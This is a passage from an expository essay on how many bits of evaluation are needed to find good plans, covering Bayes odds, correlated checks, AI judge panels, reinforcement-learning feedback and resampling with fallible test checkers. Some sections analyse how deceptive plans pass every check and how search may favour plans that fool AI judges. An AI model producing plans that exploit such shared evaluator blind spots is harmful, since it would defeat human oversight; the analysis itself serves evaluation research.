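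All these figures assume that errors are independent, so that repeating a question gives another chance of a right answer. Gu and Xu mention a variant in which the searcher may compare each pair only once, and no method can then guarantee sorting a list correctly. A person who misunderstands a certain kind of plan is closer to this variant, because they will probably misjudge it every time. The figures also count only the questions asked, not the computation needed. A computer can store a weight for each of 8.6 billion plans, but not for each of 2^1,000.

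### Whether good answers are findable once recognizable

In the 2022 discussion, two commenters argued about whether a search for AI-generated plans could get feedback of this kind. The sceptic, who had raised the ten-hour evaluation, objected that if a judge approves only one plan in 100 million, a searcher has to sample 100 million plans to expect a single approval, and nobody can train a model on such sparse data. The optimist, who had compared 7 bits with 33, replied that this would be true only if all the rejected plans looked alike. In practice, a person would rank them, and the search would move toward the better ones. The optimist cited an experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Early attempts rarely succeed, but a person can say which of two clumsy jumps looks more like a backflip. A judge could also mark the faulty part of a plan.

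The sceptic agreed that this would help, but called it a different problem and guessed that ranking would not yield 33 bits in any reasonable time if each judgement took ten hours. This guess is too pessimistic for the plan with 33 choices, but it may be right for real plans, because changing one detail of a long plan seldom makes a difference that a judge can see. The judge's comparisons are then little better than chance, and the search needs hundreds or thousands of them. The sceptic thought more detailed feedback was more promising, but doubted that anyone would work out how to provide it.

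The sceptic also argued that a system that nearly always fails usually does so for a reason. A Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert is only about 17 bits short of winning reliably, but that doesn't mean anyone can turn it into one that wins half. Its few wins may be luck, in which case there is nothing to learn from them. Researchers overcame this difficulty in Go by having programs play against versions of themselves. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half, so each result carries nearly a full bit of information, but most real plans have no such opponent.

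The optimist eventually made a more careful claim, that for the large majority of machine learning problems, anyone who can recognize good answers can find them with enough engineering. The optimist's reasons were that training neural networks generally works in practice, and that researchers have many techniques for sparse rewards, where success is rare. The sceptic thought that a large class of problems were exceptions, including reversing a hash function, driving without accidents and writing a novel as good as Harry Potter. The sceptic argued that success in each case is easy to recognize and hard to achieve. However, these examples are hard for different reasons.

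A hash function is a program that scrambles any input into a short string, and even a tiny change to the input changes the output unpredictably. Reversing it means finding an input that gives a particular output. The searcher can count how many characters of the output match, but a high count doesn't mean that the input is nearly right. The program and the output together determine which inputs are acceptable, so the searcher has enough information, but nobody knows a way to compute such an input much faster than guessing. Guessing is feasible with 33 bits, since a computer can try 8.6 billion inputs, but hopeless with 256 bits.

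The sceptic linked this to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Here "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. A guarantee that recognizable solutions are always easy to find would hold only if the answer were yes, so the sceptic was right to reject it.

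The optimist had not offered one, and replied that P versus NP concerns computing time, whereas the complaint about sparse approvals concerned missing information. The optimist added that training a neural network is also NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) in the worst case, and that anyone who relied on such results would have wrongly predicted that neural networks would perform badly. This is a good reply, because worst-case results are weak evidence about typical problems. But the distinction between information and computing time can also count against the optimist. A fast method for every NP problem would still need the evaluator's standard written out as a program. If the evaluator is a person who only says yes or no, even a proof that P equals NP would not reduce the number of draws needed.

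The main difficulty in learning accident-free driving is scarce feedback, because failures are rare. If a car crashes once in a million miles, observing whether it crashes in the next mile provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average, and this shrinks as the car improves. Near misses, hard braking and human takeovers provide graded feedback. Engineers can also stage dangerous situations in simulation, where failures are more common. Collecting all this data is expensive, but it makes steady improvement possible, and human drivers don't avoid all accidents either.

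For the novel, the main obstacles are that judgement is slow and unreliable. A reader needs many hours to reach a verdict, and readers disagree, so literary quality is probably not as easy to recognize as the sceptic supposed. An editor can give graded feedback through detailed comments on chapters and characters, but a change that improves one chapter may spoil another.

In the search for a cancer cure, a treatment that shrinks tumours slightly is a useful near miss, because researchers can try variations on it. They get no such feedback about harm to other people if the judge fails to notice it. The optimist's case is therefore stronger for finding plans that work than for finding plans that are also safe. The sceptic admitted being confused about which problems the optimist's claim applies to, and neither offered a test for identifying them.

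### When near misses don't help

Graded feedback shortens a search only if plans that score better tend to be closer to good ones. If all the plans near a single good one score equally badly, as wrong guesses at a password do, the scores can't guide the search toward it.

Scores can also lead away from the good plan. Suppose that, for the plan with 33 choices, the score rises with every wrong choice, except that the one good combination scores highest. Reforms would behave like this if each one made matters worse until all were in place. A searcher who always moves to the best plan one change away ends up with every choice wrong, unless they start at the good plan or one change from it. The chance of that is 34 in 8.6 billion, or about one in 253 million. Each start requires scoring a plan and its 33 neighbours, so this search takes at least as many evaluations as blind search.

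More often, some parts of a plan work only in combination. A drug may help only at the right dose and on the right schedule, and someone who tests it at the wrong dose will conclude that it is useless. The search time then depends mainly on the largest group of choices that must be right together, and doubles with each choice added to that group. If 999 choices fall into groups of three and the evaluator can judge each group separately, random draws find the good plan after about 2,700 checks on average, while a single group of 40 choices takes more than a trillion checks. The optimist's estimate that real plans require 1,000 to 100,000 bits is therefore less discouraging than it looks, if the groups are small and an evaluator can judge each one separately.

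In some tasks, each step of a plan can be scored separately. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a language model must list the nodes along a path through a network. One scoring rule gives a reward only if the whole path is valid. Another gives credit for reaching the target and deducts a point for each step between unconnected nodes. The second rule can score a step without checking the rest of the path, because a path to the target is valid exactly when all its steps are.

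Long chains of reasoning are harder to assess before they are finished. *RAPID* (2025), a paper on training small language models for tasks such as mathematics and coding, describes a method that rewards only complete answers. The paper cites work by the AI company DeepSeek suggesting that rewards for intermediate steps may be ineffective, because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer will end up correct. A correct line of algebra may not help solve the problem, and an error may do no harm if the model corrects it later.

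### Searching by constraints

A searcher can also rule out plans without submitting them to an evaluator. Wentworth has argued that humans and standard search algorithms mostly don't work by generating complete plans and filtering out the bad ones, though many people picture search that way. For example, someone who needs to go to the grocery store notices that free time is scarce, finds a gap in the calendar, and picks whichever shop is closest to where they will be then, leaving the exact route for later. Starting with the calendar eliminates every plan that clashes with it, so the person never has to consider those plans one by one.

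Temporarily ignoring most of the constraints, which computer scientists call relaxing the problem, can show where to look first. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line. The length of that line is easy to calculate from any position, so the searcher can put the walls back and first try the directions that shorten it. Route-finding programs use the same idea. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, they find routes to intermediate places such as Sacramento and Portland, then use the estimated remaining distance to decide which to extend, instead of listing and comparing complete routes.

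Wentworth observes that these shortcuts depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal, so a shortcut learned for one goal is often useful for others. For example, a person with little free time can start with the calendar when planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout. This helps explain how people can take on unfamiliar tasks without much trial and error.

Known constraints can rule out most plans before the evaluator judges any. If they settle 11 of the 33 binary choices, about 4.2 million of the 8.6 billion combinations remain. This reduction comes from knowledge of the problem, so the no-free-lunch theorems, which cover only black-box methods, do not limit this kind of search.

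Wentworth's account also weakens Raemon's argument that a careful reader would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. An AI that plans by constraints might rule out nearly everything before it writes its first complete plan. But it can apply only the constraints it has. A budget or a known chemical reaction is fairly easy to state, but human values are not. The evaluator still has to catch whatever the constraints leave out. Relaxed problems can also mislead, because in a maze the corridor that points most directly at the exit may be a dead end. Wentworth accepts that no general-purpose search can solve every problem that has a short description, because that would be NP-hard.

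### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a test of how much a search can achieve with yes-or-no feedback. In the version AI companies use on language models, the model attempts a task (each attempt is called an episode), an automatic check scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Training is therefore a search for a better generator, with the outcomes of the episodes as feedback.

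*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that an episode supplies about one bit of information when a model is trained with policy-gradient methods. These methods calculate how to change the model so that it would repeat an attempt more often, then multiply this change by a number that shows how much better or worse than expected the attempt was. The calculated change depends only on the model and its attempt, so the evaluator's score affects the update only through the multiplier. The update therefore can't carry more information about what the evaluator rewards than the multiplier does. If the multiplier can take B different values, that is at most log2 B bits, however large the model is.

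One experiment by Schulman and colleagues used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model trained on 5.3 million episodes, or at most 5.3 million bits by the same count. Schulman and colleagues reasoned that so little information should fit into a small part of the model. They added about 3 million adjustable parameters to a model with 8 billion, trained only the added ones, and got the same peak performance as training the whole model. This fits their estimate but doesn't confirm it, because 3 million parameters could store 6 million bits, almost 20 times the estimated amount, at the two bits per parameter they take from earlier research.

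A yes-or-no reward can also provide at most one bit per attempt, and it provides that much only if the model succeeds half the time. For groups of eight attempts, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives 1 bit per attempt for four successes, 0.81 for two and 0.54 for one. A model that succeeds once in 8.6 billion attempts gets 4 billionths of a bit from each, the same as blind search. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never earns any reward learns nothing. The one-bit limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. A system that also learns to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode.

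In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares pass/fail feedback with ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of pre-training. A reasoning task may require over 10,000 tokens before any feedback arrives, and he guesses that the longest tasks require about a million, so the model receives less than one bit for all of those tokens. Ord suggests giving partial credit instead. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. He also warns that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task,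 while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, uses this last point to explain why reinforcement learning works so well. Models often improve markedly within ten training steps. The author suggests this is because nearly every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. If only the amount of information mattered, a model should improve faster by learning to imitate its own successful attempts word by word, which supplies far more bits. The author reports that imitation works less well, but gives no measurements.

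A few bits can also be enough to locate something rare. Singling out one plan in 8.6 billion takes 33 bits. R1-Zero's training used 512 episodes per step, so ten steps could supply up to 5,120 bits, which is tiny by the standards of pre-training but 155 times what is needed. The hard part is getting the first successes. The 2026 essay argues that reinforcement learning can solve only tasks for which the pre-trained model needs a change of relatively few bits. According to the essay, this is why developers first train models on material that resembles the intended tasks, until some attempts succeed.

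Trainers can also arrange tasks in order of difficulty. If there were 33 tasks, and a model that had mastered one would succeed at the next about half the time, the early episodes on each task would each provide close to one bit of information. The model would never have to succeed at odds of one in 8.6 billion. But someone has to find such a series of tasks, and the last one has to lead to the plan people want.

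Even when this works, it can take a lot of computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more computing on each problem typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Because training is done only once, it may still take less computing overall if the model will have to solve a very large number of problems.

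## How rarely an evaluator must err, and what repeated checks add

Blind search needs 1/f draws on average when the evaluator makes no mistakes. Real evaluators reject some good plans and accept some bad ones. Accepting bad plans does more damage when good plans are rare, because the evaluator then checks many bad plans for each good one and could wrongly accept any of them.

The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of good plans that the evaluator accepts. The false acceptance rate, e, is the share of bad plans that it accepts. Out of N draws, about fN are good, and the evaluator accepts tfN of them. The other (1 − f)N are bad, and it accepts e(1 − f)N of those. Dividing the first number of acceptances by the second gives the odds that an accepted plan is good:

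odds = f/(1 − f) × t/e

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Before evaluation, the odds that a plan is good are f/(1 − f), and an acceptance multiplies them by t/e. Precision, the share of accepted plans that are good, equals odds/(1 + odds), using the updated odds.

An evaluator that accepts 90% of good plans and one bad plan in 1,000 has a t/e of 900. If one plan in 100 is good, the odds that an accepted plan is good are about 9 to 1, a precision of 90%. If one plan in 10 billion is good, the same evaluator accepts about 11 million bad plans for every good one.

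The evaluator's discrimination in bits is log2(t/e), the number of times an acceptance doubles the odds that a plan is good. When good plans are rare, the odds before evaluation are almost equal to f, so an accepted plan is more likely good than bad only if the discrimination exceeds the rarity. An evaluator with a t/e ratio of 900 has 9.8 bits, which is enough for a rarity of 6.6 bits but not for 33.2. The table shows the highest false acceptance rate an evaluator can have if it accepts every good plan.

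| Acceptable fraction | Rarity in bits | Highest e for even odds | Highest e for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 9,801 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 1 in a million | 1 in 99 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 990 billion |
| 1 in 10^50 | 166.1 | 1 in 10^50 | 1 in 10^52 |

Testing can't confirm the lower rates. To show with 95% confidence that e is below one in 10 billion, an evaluator would have to reject about 30 billion known bad plans in a row.

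The requirement differs between kinds of bad plans. In the earlier example, one plan in a million works and one working plan in 1,000 is harmless. There are about a billion useless plans for every good one, so the evaluator needs 30 bits of discrimination against useless plans, but only 10 bits against plans that work but do harm. An experiment or an automatic test might supply the 30 bits, so that a human judge would only have to supply the 10 bits against harmful plans.

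The false acceptance rate also depends on the generator, because it is an average over the bad plans that the generator proposes. In the drug example, 100 of the trillion possible plans are good, and a generator that obeys known chemistry proposes only a million plans, including all 100. Suppose the evaluator would accept all 100 good plans and 900 bad ones from the full trillion, and all 900 obey the chemistry. The better generator multiplies both f and e by a million, so the searcher needs far fewer draws to find an accepted plan, but the odds that the plan is good stay at 1 to 9. A generator improves precision only if it leaves out bad plans that the evaluator would have accepted.

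### Conservation of expected evidence

A plan is good either together with an acceptance or together with a rejection. If H means that the plan is good and E that the evaluator accepts it, then P(H) = P(H, E) + P(H, not E). Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

The average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to arise, therefore equals the probability beforehand. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). A LessWrong reference entry with the same title gives its usual names in probability theory, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

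Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a 1631 complaint by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be good. A wicked life and a virtuous life can't both be evidence of guilt. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a plan more because it is detailed has to trust a sketchy plan less.

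The rule allows the two changes to differ in size. Suppose one plan in 10 billion is good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good plans with a precision of 90%. An acceptance, which happens on average once in 10 billion draws, raises the probability that a plan is good from one in 10 billion to 0.9. A rejection, which happens on nearly every draw, lowers it from one in 10 billion to one in 100 billion. The rise and the fall cancel when each is multiplied by its probability of happening.

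Now let a be the share of draws that the evaluator accepts, q its precision and r the share of rejected plans that are good. The rule says that f = aq + (1 − a)r. Since r can't be negative, aq is at most f, and so

a ≤ f/q

An evaluator with precision q therefore accepts at most a fraction f/q of the draws, so the searcher waits at least q/f draws on average for an acceptance. If one plan in 10 billion is good, the average wait is at least 5 billion draws at 50% precision and at least 9.9 billion at 99%. Going from 50% to 99% only about doubles the minimum wait. The difficulty is in building an evaluator that reliable, which requires 6.6 more bits of discrimination.

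The bound can also show that an evaluator is too lenient. If a user approves half of an oracle's plans in the long run, as in the scenario Wentworth criticized, but only one plan in a million is good, then at most one in 500,000 approved plans is good. A high approval rate is reassuring only if there is separate reason to think that the oracle often proposes good plans.

Conservation of expected evidence fixes the average probability over all the verdicts an evaluator might give, much as the no-free-lunch theorems fix a search method's average performance over all conceivable problems. Both allow very high values in a small share of cases. Montañez proved that the share of favourable problems is at most p/q, where p is the success rate of blind search. This limit has the same form as f/q because in both cases a quantity that is never negative and has a small average can be large only rarely.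 *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) extends his limit to a wider class of measures of success.

The two averages differ in how much they constrain a real search. Someone can reasonably dismiss the no-free-lunch average because it mostly covers problems that nobody will face. The other average covers the verdicts in a single search, and it holds for any consistent set of probabilities, however regular the world is. But it applies only to draws from a fixed base distribution. If the searcher learns from rejected plans and improves the generator, f rises and the limit rises with it.

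### One harmful plan in a million

In the 2022 discussion, one commenter argued that any test for harm will miss some harmful plans, and gave the example of a test that misses one in a million. The commenter called such a miss a false negative, because the test finds no harm, but here it counts as a false acceptance. If the test passes all good plans, that miss rate gives it 19.9 bits of discrimination.

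With 100 harmful plans for every good one, the test passes 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. With a million harmful plans for every good one, it passes as many harmful plans as good ones. With 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, it passes 10^44 harmful plans for each good one.

The dispute began with two fractions of good plans, 1% (about 7 bits) and one in 10 billion (about 33 bits). The same test passes about 10,000 good plans for each bad one at the first fraction and 10,000 bad plans for each good one at the second. The two cases therefore differ qualitatively if the evaluator has 20 bits of discrimination and no way to get more, although the optimist had seen no clear qualitative difference between them.

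The commenter expected the problem to get worse on harder tasks, because a complex setting offers more ways to do unexpected harm than to do good, so good plans would become rare faster than harmful ones. Another commenter answered that this trend matters less than the actual numbers, since the evaluator only has to discriminate well enough to find a plan for the task at hand, not for every possible task. That is correct, but nobody in the discussion could say how many bits of discrimination that would take.

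### What repeated checks add

One reply to the example was that a fixed error rate doesn't fix the number of bits. A judge who wrongly passes one harmful plan in 128 provides at most 7 bits, but people can double-check their answers and combine several sources of information. If every check must accept the plan, the odds become

odds = f/(1 − f) × (t1/e1) × (t2/e2) × …

Here t2 is the share of good plans passing the first check that also pass the second, and e2 is the same share for bad plans. The shares for later checks are defined the same way. The checks are independent if, for good plans and bad plans alike, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Each check then adds as many bits as it would alone, and the total is their sum.

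Five independent checks that each pass every good plan and one bad plan in 128 together provide 35 bits of evidence. If good plans have a rarity of 33 bits, the surplus is 2 bits, so the odds that an accepted plan is good are 4 to 1. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the rarity in bits, so a rarity of 1,000 bits needs only 143 such checks.

The commenter who gave the example objected that real checks aren't independent. Suppose one bad plan in 1,000 passes every check, while each of the rest has an independent 1 in 128 chance of passing each check. After n checks, the share of bad plans still accepted is 1/1,000 + (999/1,000)/128^n. This share never falls below 1 in 1,000, so no number of checks can provide more than 10 bits.

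| Number of checks | Bits if independent | Accepted plans at a rarity of 33 bits | Bits with the shared error | Accepted plans at a rarity of 33 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 67 million bad per good | 6.8 | 76 million bad per good |
| 2 | 14 | 524,000 bad per good | 9.9 | 9.1 million bad per good |
| 3 | 21 | 4,096 bad per good | 10.0 | 8.6 million bad per good |
| 5 | 35 | 4 good per bad | 10.0 | 8.6 million bad per good |
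| 10 | 70 | 137 billion good per bad | 10.0 | 8.6 million bad per good |

The second check adds only about 3 bits, and the third adds almost nothing. However many checks there are, a plan that passes them all is more likely to be good than bad only if bad plans that pass every check are rarer than good plans. Checking can provide more than 7 bits, as stated in the reply, but the number depends on the errors that the checks share.

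The commenter also guessed that the number of checks would grow faster than the complexity of the problem. This can happen when the checks are weak, but not useless, against certain plans. If the deceptive one in 1,000 have an independent 90% chance of passing each check, every further check removes a tenth of the remaining deceptive plans and provides 0.15 bits against them. Reaching 35 bits then takes about 165 checks instead of five, provided that good plans always pass.

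### When agreement lowers confidence

Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how strongly witnesses' identifications at a police line-up support a suspect's guilt. They used rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at these line-ups pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

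If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 59%. No number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95%. Ten people with such poor memories would rarely all agree at a fair line-up, even about a guilty suspect, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish rule that anticipates this result. In the Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, the defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict.

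The same thing happens to plans if good ones sometimes fail a check that deceptive ones always pass. Suppose each check in the shared-error example now rejects 10% of good plans. Two checks then provide 9.6 bits, but five provide only 9.2 and ten only 8.4, because each further check removes some good plans and leaves the deceptive ones.

Automatic checks can also share errors. Cryptographic software checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a randomized test, and each run that fails to prove the number composite (not prime) is further evidence that it is prime. Gunn and colleagues calculate that some analyses of this procedure underestimate its error rate by a factor of up to 2^80, or 80 bits, because they leave out rare computer faults.

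### How independent AI judges are

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same answer and count the votes. A common measure of what the extra judges add is the effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. n_eff equals n when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. However many judges there are, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

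*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators determined the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. The shared errors therefore reduced the odds of being right by a factor of about 1,000, or 10 bits.

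Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge can disagree with most annotators without being careless. But Kohli found that differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that more accurate judges may share more of their errors. When asked which of two answers was better, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help, since frontier models had an average error correlation of 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

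The number of bits a unanimous acceptance provides depends on how often every judge accepts the same bad plan. This can't be calculated from the effective number, n_eff, which only summarizes the correlation between errors. Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make majority decisions less reliable even as the average correlation falls. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong together 5.1% of the time. If all nine accepted bad plans that often, a unanimous acceptance would provide at most 4.3 bits.

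These experiments measured fairly common errors on ordinary questions, so they don't show how often the same models would all accept a bad plan when each does so only once in a million times. The search may also favour plans that fool the judges, which would make shared errors more common among accepted plans than among random ones.

### Making checks more independent

Basing each check on different evidence is probably the most effective way to make checks independent. Five reviewers who read the same description of a drug plan will all miss a danger that the description leaves out. A laboratory test of the drug can reveal it, because the result doesn't depend on what the plan's author wrote. However, two laboratory tests will both be wrong if they use the same contaminated sample.

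Checks can also differ in method. A calculation from known chemistry and an experiment on cells rest on different assumptions, so a bad plan that gets past the first is no more likely than other bad plans to get past the second. Rephrasing a request is a much smaller change. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, two AI judges given the same style of instructions shared no more errors than two given different styles. Training a second copy of a model from a different random starting point added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges.

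Different people bring different knowledge, but people with the same training may share the same misconceptions. On the sentence pairs, Kohli gives an effective number of 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 for the AI judges. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

Adding weaker judges can increase independence without improving the decision much. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own.

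A searcher can test for shared errors by giving the checks known bad plans and counting how many pass them all. Two independent checks that are each wrong once in 128 would both accept one bad plan in 16,384. To confirm that rate, the searcher would have to test about 49,000 bad plans and find that none pass both checks, which is feasible for software. Confirming the 35 bits claimed for five checks would take about 100 billion bad plans, so a claim like that depends partly on an argument for why the checks should fail for different reasons.

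### The cost of rejecting good plans

False rejections mainly make the search longer. The average number of draws until the evaluator accepts a good plan is 1/(ft), so rejecting half of all good plans doubles it. A longer search is often worthwhile if the evaluator also becomes better at telling good plans from bad ones. For example, a reviewer who demands stronger evidence might accept half as many good plans and a tenth as many bad ones, which doubles the number of draws but adds 2.3 bits of discrimination.

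Requiring every check to accept a plan increases the share of good plans rejected. If five independent checks each reject 10% of good plans, 59% of good plans pass all five. The search then takes 1.7 times as many draws, and the odds at a rarity of 33 bits fall from 4:1 to about 2.4:1. If each check rejects half of the good plans, only one in 32 passes all five, and the odds fall to 1:8.

Accepting any plan that passes at least four of the five checks would recover many of the lost good plans. If each check rejects 10% of good plans, 92% of good plans would then be accepted. But bad plans would need to pass only four checks too, so discrimination would drop from 34.2 bits to 25.6. At a rarity of 33 bits, about 170 bad plans would be accepted for each good one.

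Extra checks need not add much work if the searcher runs them one at a time and stops at the first rejection. With five independent checks that each pass one bad plan in 128, a bad plan undergoes 1.008 checks on average. The searcher can therefore start with the check that takes the least work and save the more demanding ones for the few plans that pass the earlier checks.

These calculations assume that each new good plan has an independent chance of acceptance. But an evaluator may reject every good plan of a certain kind, such as those that rely on an unfamiliar treatment. The search can then succeed only if there are good plans of other kinds, no matter how many plans are drawn.

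## Experiments on resampling with imperfect checkers

A language model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, so researchers can measure how much an imperfect evaluator limits a search. In a typical experiment, a model generates N answers to a problem, and an evaluator, called a checker or verifier in this literature, accepts some of them. The researcher selects one accepted answer as final and compares it with a more reliable standard, such as an answer key or a much larger set of tests.

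Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is correct, and accuracy is the share for which the submitted answer is correct. With a perfect checker the two would be equal, so the gap between them is the accuracy lost to the checker's errors.

### Coverage over thousands of draws

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They drew 10,000 answers per problem on four of the sets, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real faults in published software. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the eight models in the older, open Pythia family solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of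 the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one.

The 56% figure measures coverage, which counts a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's scoring tests. On problems without automatic tests, the gap between coverage and accuracy was very large. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions, the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. The best accuracy from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

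A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 draws, because some wrong answer will be more common. That limit doesn't explain why the reward model also missed correct answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and judged over 90% of it valid, so a better checker would have had valid reasoning to detect.

They also found software tests that reject correct programs. In SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results on the same code, and sometimes failed the official solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had solutions labelled correct that failed the tests. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Others have program-generated test inputs that break the problem's own rules. A model working on such a problem has to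 find a correct program that also happens to pass the faulty tests, so acceptable answers are rarer than correct ones.

### The cost of accepting wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the opposite error, in which the checker accepts a wrong program. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the checker and judged correctness by the extended tests. One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded the numbers down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

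Drawing more answers to a given problem doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The checker's precision therefore limits accuracy however much computing is available, as the odds formula for rare plans implies. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 answers per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and found that weaker models had a lower limit. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited draws.

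This changes how many attempts are worthwhile if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified model that uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy, and Llama answers them correctly 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it answers them correctly 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

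From these values one can calculate the result of each attempt, given that the tests rejected all the earlier ones:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most accepted answers are wrong. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, the searcher should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, it is better not to try.

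The measured results were similar, though less uniform. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best number was often below ten at other penalties too, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing. But for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose slowly as attempts increased, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the only reason to stop early is the cost of computing.

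### A formula for success with a fallible checker

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for accuracy when the searcher submits a randomly chosen accepted answer. Here f is again the share of draws that are correct, and t and e are the checker's true and false acceptance rates. The checker accepts a draw with probability s = ft + e(1 − f), and

success = (ft/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

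The factor in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N answers, and ft/s is the checker's precision. As N grows, the chance of an acceptance approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches ft/s.

Suppose that 10% of draws are correct, and that the checker accepts 90% of correct draws (t = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (e = 0.05). Then 9% of all draws are both correct and accepted (ft = 0.09), and 13.5% are accepted in total (s = 0.135), so the precision is 0.09/0.135, or 67%.

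| Draws | Coverage | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
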